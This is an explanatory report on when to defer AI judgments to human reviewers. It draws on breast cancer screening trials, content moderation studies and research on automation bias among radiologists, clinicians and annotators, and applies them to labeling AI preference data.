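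The value of a review depends on both considerations:

L(x) × [h(x) − p(x)]

Here L(x) is the harm a wrong decision on case x would do, and h(x) and p(x) are, as before, the human's and the AI's chances of being right. A risk score helps a hospital estimate L(x). To estimate the difference between h(x) and p(x), the hospital has to compare past human and AI verdicts with what later turned out to be true.

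### CoDoC

CoDoC, a system from Google, makes that comparison. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that for each past case it needs the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and the true answer, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't use the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

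CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each level of the AI's score. It accepts the AI's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician in between. This resembles a confidence threshold on preference labels, except that CoDoC sets the limits of the middle range by measuring how accurate clinicians are within it.

On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. It would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

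All these results come from historical data. The clinicians gave their opinions during their ordinary work, without CoDoC, and they might have judged the middle-range cases differently if they had received only those. Like a confidence threshold, CoDoC also can't distinguish between cases with the same score.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomized test of AI in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial compared this double reading with a system that used AI to decide how many radiologists read each one.

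In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used a commercial AI called Transpara to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score covered about a tenth of examinations.

| Risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | AI marks on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | about 70% | one | no |
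| 8–9 | about 20% | one | yes |
| 10 | about 10% | two | yes |

The radiologists saw the risk score for every examination. Where the AI had marked suspicious areas, they looked at the image first without the marks and then with them. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

With one reader for 90% of examinations and two for the rest, the average is 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction among the first 80,000 women was 44.3%, with 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group with standard double reading, including those at meetings to settle difficult cases. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

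Those early results couldn't establish whether the AI group had more missed cancers. To find out, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are detected between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results, which covered about 106,000 women.

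| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening identified, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AI may well do so.

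The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Judging from the published rates, it came mostly from finding about 75 more cancers at screening, with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Lång and colleagues list this problem, known as overdiagnosis, among the possible side effects to examine.

MASAI is strong evidence for triage by risk, but it didn't test whether hospitals can accept AI verdicts without human review, because at least one radiologist read each image. The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effects of the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about the highest-risk examinations.

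The same arrangement would save a developer of preference labels very little, because one person would still have to read every pair. A developer could instead match human attention to risk, for instance by always having people label pairs about drug doses, however confident the AI labeler is. That would require an estimate of harm separate from the labeler's confidence.

Risk scores also miss some cases. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same AI gave a score of 10 to 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening. Many of those with lower scores were probably impossible to see at the time. In other studies, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

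### A threshold that failed in London

Three UK studies from March 2026 examined other ways to use AI. The first, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested a Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 women. It counted any cancer found within 39 months, including those that radiologists had missed. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human reader.

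The researchers then ran the AI at 12 London screening sites, where it processed images from 9,266 women without affecting their care. They had chosen a recall threshold for each of the two local screening services, using data mostly from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

The AI still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images. One likely reason was the X-ray equipment. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016.

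After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues set stricter thresholds to keep the AI's recall rate at most two percentage points above the first reader's. At one service, the AI then recalled 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%, which just met the target. At the other, the AI recalled 10% and the reader 4.7%, far above the target even though the threshold was based on recent local data. The number of recalls also varied a lot from week to week.

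The researchers relied mainly on recall rates because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. A high recall rate can show that a threshold is too sensitive, but it doesn't show how many cancers the AI has missed, and only 73 women in the live test had a cancer found at screening. Similarly, a developer who monitors how many preference pairs an AI labeler defers can't tell from that number how many of the others it labeled wrongly.

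New software can change the scores too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 examinations. For cancers found at screening, the AUROC was 0.949 for version 1.7, which MASAI used, and 0.976 for version 2.1. The newer version ranks cases better, but a hospital would still need to check that its old cut-offs suit the new scores.

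### When people overrule a correct AI

Many screening programs have a third step, arbitration, in which people make the final decision on difficult cases. Some UK centers arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, and others arbitrate whenever either reader wants to recall a woman. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to arbitration when the Google AI replaces the second reader.

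They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two centers and had 22 professionals arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it. The final results were about equally accurate with and without AI. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. (Sensitivity is lower than in MASAI because the researchers also counted cancers found at the next screening round, three years later.)

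Before arbitration, however, the AI and the first reader together had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, and only 8.8% remained flagged afterward. For cancers found at the next round, the share fell from 34.0% to 8.1%. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer.

They had some reason to do so. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of those 93 cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84, and only the cancer in another 24. The change in specificity means that arbitration also spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall. But about 117 women with cancer were not recalled who would have been without arbitration. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman.

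These arbitrators did well when the AI was wrong but badly when it had detected something before people could recognize it. Sending every disagreement to people is therefore a poor substitute for estimating whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. A hurried reviewer could likewise overrule an AI labeler that detects a subtle error in a chatbot's response.

Additional arbitration also offset some of the time the AI saved. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the center that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the center that reviewed every proposed recall. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

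### Looking again at cases people had cleared

In the third study, GEMINI, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used AI in live screening of 10,889 women in Aberdeen (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, people looked at her images again.

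The AI flagged 1,345 women for a second look. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. That is one extra cancer found per 122 reviews, and 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Four of the 11 women had already gone through arbitration, so people had considered those cases difficult and still cleared them.

The AI checked people's accepted decisions, which reverses the usual direction of deferral. A developer could do the same with human preference labels by having a person recheck each label that a confident AI labeler disagrees with. This would correct some human mistakes, but none that the AI shares.

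GEMINI also simulated ways to reduce the reading workload. In one version, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. This cut reading by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. In another, the AI also replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first on a recall, which cut reading by 44% but missed one cancer. A person still read every image in both versions. The simulations assume that the first reader would be just as careful if no human colleague would read the image afterward.

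### Comparing the strategies

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million examinations and compared conventional reading with three ways of using AI. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Use of AI | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
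| Replacing one human reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Showing marks to human readers | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

Triage looks best overall, because it found as many cancers with fewer recalls and reduced initial readings by 44% to 70% in most studies. Replacing one reader usually halved initial readings, but arbitrations roughly quadrupled in some studies. Showing marks to readers didn't reduce the number of images they read, and only two studies tested it.

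"Triage" covers very different arrangements. In MASAI, a radiologist read every image. Other systems declared low-risk examinations normal without any reader, and some also recalled the highest-risk women automatically. A Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues did both, and sent the examinations in between to two radiologists. This is the closest match to a confidence threshold on preference labels. Across 114,421 examinations, the simulated system would have found 779 cancers, compared with 791 in normal practice, and recalled 541 fewer women. About 63% of the images would not have been read by a radiologist.

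Each triage study set its threshold to preserve the program's usual sensitivity, which makes the equal detection rates less impressive. Most of the 13 studies were also simulations on past data. Only seven checked a cancer registry for cancers among women whom screening had cleared. Without that check, a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed doesn't count against either.

Clearing images without a human reader is attractive because over 99% of screening mammograms contain no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. In MASAI's standard group, radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women. If 10% to 13% of those cancers had risk scores below 10, as in the earlier studies, then only 0.6 to 0.7 of every 1,000 images with scores that low contained a cancer that radiologists would have found. An AI preference labeler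 that is right 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 pairs. But one missed cancer does far more harm than one wrong preference label, so even a much lower error rate can be unacceptable in screening.

A hospital can't assume that an average result will apply to its own patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI working alone and found an average AUROC of 0.890, but estimated that the figure in a new setting could plausibly fall between 0.731 and 0.960. The paper concludes that research up to 2025 supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an independent replacement for radiologists, and that each program should test it locally first.

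### Predicting errors in content moderation

Content moderation is closer to preference labeling in one respect, because language models do the judging and written policies define the right answer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong and sends those cases to people.

The language model reads a post or examines a video and answers with one of four digits. One digit means the content breaks a given rule, and another means it doesn't. The third means the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because a video has no transcript. The fourth means the policy is unclear, for example because it doesn't cover this kind of case.

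A second, much simpler model then estimates the chance that the verdict is right. It uses the probabilities behind the digit, the language model's stated confidence and whether the verdict was one of the inconclusive answers. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the case goes to a moderator. The simpler model learns from past verdicts with known answers, so the language model needs no retraining.

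The researchers tested the method on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the texts, it achieved an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single signal. The test set contained about 900 verdicts, of which 150 were wrong. The table's counts of errors caught are calculated from the accuracy scores that Bachar and colleagues published.

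| Rule | Sent to people | Errors caught | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 0 | 0 | $127 |
| Threshold on the gap between the top two probabilities | 331 | 117 | $132 |
| Combined signals | 148 | 105 | $38 |

The combined signals caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. However, the fall in cost from $132 to $38 is misleading because the formula counts each caught error twice, first by leaving out the damage from that error and then by subtracting the same damage.

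The researchers assumed that each review counted as about 0.64 undetected errors. Accepting every verdict without human review then gives a total equivalent to 150 errors. With the combined signals, 45 errors remain and the 148 reviews count as 95 more, for a total of 140, which is about 7% lower. The simpler threshold gives a total of 245, much worse than having no human review.

At that price, a review is worthwhile only if the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong, even if the reviewer is never wrong. About 71% of the verdicts that the system sent to people were wrong, so reviewing them was barely worthwhile. A platform with cheaper reviews or costlier errors would benefit more.

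On the videos, reported costs fell for most of the language models, but not for Qwen3-14B or Llama 3.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the combined signals separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well than a single signal did (AUROC 0.683 versus 0.752).

Bachar and colleagues also had the language model write out its reasoning before answering. This inflated its confidence and made calibration worse, so they left those results out of their main comparison. Lee and colleagues had found that reasoning first brought preference labels closer to human ones. A developer who adds reasoning to improve an AI labeler's labels should therefore set the confidence threshold again afterward.

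The two inconclusive answers are useful because they call for different responses. A senior moderator may be able to find missing evidence or make a judgment. If the policy is unclear, the platform would do better to rewrite it, just as a developer should settle questions about its own standards. The cost tests suggest that these answers help predict errors, but they don't show that the language model usually gives the right reason for its uncertainty.

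No moderators reviewed cases in these experiments. The calculations treat human answers as always correct, so the system estimates how reliable the AI is and ignores differences in human skill. It doesn't prioritize cases by risk, because it weights every error equally. Missing a credible threat is much worse than missing a mild insult, and Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from real errors varies with severity.

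### How each field learns about its mistakes

A missed breast cancer often causes symptoms or turns up at the next screening, so hospitals can discover the error whether a person or an AI cleared the woman. If radiologists recall a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the mistake much sooner.

Hospitals learn about missed cancers slowly and incompletely. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. A hospital that changed its threshold today would need years to measure the effect on missed cancers, and by then it might have new machines and software. Unless hospitals link their records to a cancer registry, they may never learn about women whose cancer another clinic found.

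Content moderation gets faster feedback from appeals. Users can object when a platform removes their posts, and a moderator can reverse the decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to offer this process and to report how many decisions they reverse. When a platform wrongly leaves a harmful post up, other users may report it.

Appeals are a biased sample of mistakes, though. Some people don't bother to appeal, and others appeal correct decisions. If a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 500 appeals and reverses 200 of them, it has reversed 40% of appeals but only 2% of removals. The true error rate could be well above 2%, because nobody has rechecked the other 9,500 posts.

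A wrong preference label usually produces no feedback. The label doesn't cause either response in the pair to be sent to a user, so no user can report the mistake. The label affects users only indirectly, through the chatbot's answers to other prompts. If users later complain that the chatbot is too wordy, the developer may suspect that the labels favored long responses, but can't trace the complaint to particular pairs.

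The developer therefore has to pay for an audit of a sample of the accepted pairs. The audit gives feedback sooner than waiting for cancers to appear does in screening, and its results are more representative than appeals are in content moderation. It is less conclusive than a biopsy because two people can prefer different responses without either being wrong.

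## How reviewers behave on the cases they are sent

A developer who defers preference pairs to human reviewers has to estimate how often the reviewers will be right. The estimate usually comes from labels that people gave with no AI involved. In a working system, reviewers may see the AI's verdict beside the pair, or at least know that the AI was unsure about it. Either can change their judgment, so their accuracy depends partly on what the developer shows them.

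### Automation bias and its opposite

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. People show this bias when they accept a wrong suggestion despite the evidence, or overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

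The opposite mistake is to reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A capable model can also fail to help for other reasons. In a trial with 50 physicians, the median score on difficult written cases was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure why access to the model helped the physicians so little. They may have dismissed its correct suggestions or asked it poor questions.

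On deferred cases, the AI's advice is at its weakest, so ignoring it costs little. Copying it defeats the purpose of the review. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability p, and the reviewer simply copies the AI on a share a of the cases, chosen at random. The reviewer's accuracy is then

(1 − a)h + ap

and the gain over accepting the AI's labels is

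(1 − a)(h − p)

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. A reviewer who copies the AI's verdict gives the developer a label it already had, so if people had done this on half of those sentences, the gain would have been 5.4 points for the same number of reviews.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

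In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

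| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can't predict how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. The researchers invented the suggestions, no patient's care depended on the answers, and Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of AI systems in clinical use. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so the gap includes any help the right ones gave.

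The high error rate in the mammogram experiment is less of an objection for deferral, because a system that defers its doubtful cases sends people the ones where the AI is often wrong. Jain and colleagues' AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences below the threshold, a higher rate than in that experiment. If reviewers see the AI's verdict on such cases, they will often get bad advice.

Two smaller experiments suggest that expertise protects people better than the mammogram results imply. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a commercial AI tool that marks possible brain aneurysms (bulges in the arteries). Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the tool, which had marked something harmless in half of them. The three least experienced readers rated 63% of those harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm without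 the tool, but only 23% with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating to 63% either way. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

The same tool raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced readers detected from 69% to 100%. Whether the tool is good for these readers overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a false alarm does.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used written reports of invented cases, which makes its task more like labeling text. Twenty radiology residents read each report with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and recommended the next step. Residents in their first three years chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in later years, who had completed a breast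 imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

A developer who sends chemistry questions to chemists can therefore expect them to resist wrong advice to some extent. But most preference labels come from people without special training in the prompt's subject, who probably respond to such advice more like the junior residents.

### What annotators do with suggestions

Researchers have found similar effects among people who label text. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview alone and another after seeing GPT-4's labels for it. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa as a percentage, was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels. They also worked more than twice as fast with the labels, at 225 words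 a minute instead of 96.

The experiment was very small, with only eight labeled transcripts. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels got worse, since some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the experts' first thoughts, and there was no independent answer key. But an earlier stage of the study, in which the experts drew up a list of topics, gives some reason for concern. The pair who saw GPT-4's proposed list ended up with 12 topics, while the pair who worked without it found 27. GPT-4's list left out policing and surveillance, a topic the experts later insisted on keeping.

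Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger test and registered its design in advance. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions, mainly about health and vaccines in New York. Five workers labeled each quotation, choosing from a list of themes. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted.

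When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five gave only 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they saw the suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Using several annotators did not prevent this, because all five saw the same suggestion. When the suggested answers were already highlighted, the share of GPT-4's labels on which all five agreed rose from 8% to 38%. A developer who uses agreement between annotators as a quality check would have taken this for an improvement.

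GPT-4's text suggestions changed how the community appeared in the results. Working alone, the crowdworkers found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. With the suggestions, they found 19.

The suggestions also saved no time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident about the task and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so those checks would not have revealed the change in their labels.

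Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4 itself by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases.

That inflation would undermine the tests developers use to set a confidence threshold. If people labeling the calibration set can see the AI's verdicts, the AI will seem to agree with people more than it does. A threshold that is too low may then pass the test, and the developer will accept more wrong labels while believing it has met its error target.

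### When the human label comes from an AI

Even if a developer hides its AI labeler's verdict from a paid annotator, the annotator can paste the pair into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's label. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors helping improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), the work included evaluation tasks, and the project's internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

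Dismissals show that the practice exists but not how common it is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from crowdworkers, cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers rely on language models for writing tasks. Researchers have tried banning the tools, disabling copy and paste, and presenting the text as an image, but these measures only reduce the problem.

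The estimate may not apply to preference labels. Choosing one of two responses takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators have less to gain from using a chatbot. Cheating is also harder to detect, since a click leaves no text to examine. Annotators are probably most tempted to cheat when the responses are long and technical, and an AI labeler may well be unsure about many of those cases.

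If a reviewer asks a chatbot about a deferred pair, the developer is unknowingly deferring to another model instead of a person. AI labelers often share the mistakes they are most confident in, and they may also find the same pairs difficult. The developer therefore pays for a human opinion but may get one that repeats the original labeler's. The harm is greater in a calibration set, where the chatbot's errors would count as correct answers.

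### Telling reviewers that the AI has deferred

Reviewers may know that a case was sent to them because the AI was unsure, even if they never see the AI's verdict. Most research on deferral assumes that this knowledge doesn't affect their answers. It combines the AI's answers with human answers collected earlier and calculates how accurate the two would be together.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The 198 participants looked at 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred and said whether each contained an animal, which could be distant or camouflaged. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both the notice and the prediction.

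People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure reading times or effort. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the notice.

The researchers selected the 80 photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. Compared with no message, a right prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so a right prediction could change fewer answers.

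If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would improve accuracy only when the AI was right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs:

8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 0.63

The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred in the full test set. At that rate, showing people its predictions would lower their accuracy by about 0.7 points, a smaller drop than in the experiment.

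The study also shows that average accuracy can overstate how well people do on deferred cases. Volunteers who labeled the whole collection were individually right about 96% of the time, but participants in the experiment, working without any message, were right on fewer than 60% of the deferred photographs. Although the two groups were different people and the researchers had balanced the sample, most of the drop must come from the difficulty of the photographs.

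Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would hold for other tasks, and a later experiment with clinicians turned out differently. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own treatment. An AI scored each condition separately.

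The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw every AI score. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were likely to mislead them. These results cover only the conditions on which the system would defer:

| | No AI | All AI scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
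| Patients who needed a treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores partly restored accuracy, and the remaining difference from working without AI wasn't statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to their original level, but clinicians still failed to treat many more patients who needed treatment, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

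When the AI showed nothing about a condition, the clinicians apparently took this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition was present. The scores still on the screen may instead have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the experienced group also differed in age and training.

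The cases without AI always came first in the experiment, so tiredness could account for some of the later errors. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and hid every wrong one. A real system would let some wrong scores through, and clinicians might trust those more because the AI had withheld uncertain scores on other cases.

The different forms of deferral may explain why the notice helped in one experiment and not in the other. In the photograph study, the AI deferred on the whole question. In the clinical study, it answered some questions about a patient and left others blank. An AI labeler that rates accuracy, safety and style separately, and defers only on safety, is more like the clinical system. A reviewer could take the blank safety rating to mean that the AI found no problem. When a labeler defers on a simple choice between two responses,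 reviewers are more likely to misread the deferral as a sign that the two are about equally good, which could lead them to call more ties. Neither study tested this.

### How the mix of cases shifts judgment

Deferral changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees, and people adjust to that mix. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using 758 mammograms from ordinary Swedish screening. Half came from women who had cancer, compared with well under 1% in normal screening. Three radiologists who didn't know the proportion reread the images, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

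| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Rereading without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Rereading with AI | 75% | 86% |

With so many cancers among the cases, the radiologists found more of them and raised far more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously became quicker to suspect it.

Such a shift can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a woman has cancer after a reader sees her image equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more often the visible signs occur in women with cancer than in healthy women. Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer. If one woman in 200 has cancer, the odds after seeing the shadow are 20 to 199, or a probability of about 9%. If half of the women have cancer, the odds are 20 to 1, or about 95%. The same image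 then justifies a different decision. Problems arise when readers apply habits from one pile to another, or when the developer measured their accuracy on a different mix of cases.

The AI in this study used a threshold suited to ordinary screening, and it moved the readers' decisions back toward that standard. With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it. Their reading time fell by 38%.

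The later readings are hard to compare with the original screening, because different radiologists read the images then, and they knew about each woman's symptoms and past biopsies, which the later readers didn't. Two of the three later readers also co-wrote the study. The comparison between rereading with and without AI is more reliable, because the same people did both.

The mix of cases sent to reviewers matters less when they choose the better of two responses than when they judge whether a response is harmful or contains an error. If the developer shows the two responses in random order, each position should win about half the time whatever the mix. But if the AI settles the clear cases and defers the suspicious ones, reviewers judging harm will see a far higher proportion of harmful responses than users do, and may start to see harm in harmless ones. The mix also affects how far reviewers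 trust the AI. If they have learned from deferred cases that its verdict is often wrong, they may overrule it too readily when they later check its confident labels.

### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues tested what reviewers should see when they judge deferred cases. Their AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could show or hide each part. Ten separate groups of about 72 people judged the sentences the AI was less certain about. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw a different display.

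The table gives the main results for the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. People working alone were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it misjudged. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from those figures.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
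| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | worse |
| Two opposing arguments | no clear change | no clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed the AI too often. They did best when the AI was right, but the harm when it was wrong canceled out the benefit. Only the display of search results with evidence significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3%. Quotations could be accurate and useful to a person even when they failed to lead the AI to the right answer.

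The opposing arguments came from a simple form of debate in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help people when the AI's own verdict was right. Raters may have ignored the display because it contained twice as much text as the next longest one. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display and took a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's own labels on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to people without assistance.

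Some of the gain over unassisted routing may come from practice. The assisted round was open to previous participants, while the 89.3% figure came from the first round, when the raters were new to the task. Practiced raters without assistance later reached 90.3%, although with fewer ratings per sentence.

In that later round, evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made practiced raters significantly less accurate than they were without help. This fits the formula for copying, in which each copied verdict lowers accuracy by h − p on average. Practice had raised h, while the AI's accuracy on these sentences stayed the same. A display that suits new reviewers can become harmful within a few rounds of work, even if the AI doesn't change.

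### Choosing what reviewers see

The simplest way to keep the AI from influencing reviewers is blind labeling, in which they see the pair but nothing from the AI. Hiding the AI's verdict loses little on deferred cases, where it is least useful. Blind labels are essential for calibration sets, since labels made after seeing the AI's output make the AI look more accurate than it is. However, blind reviewers get no help with facts that take a long time to look up.

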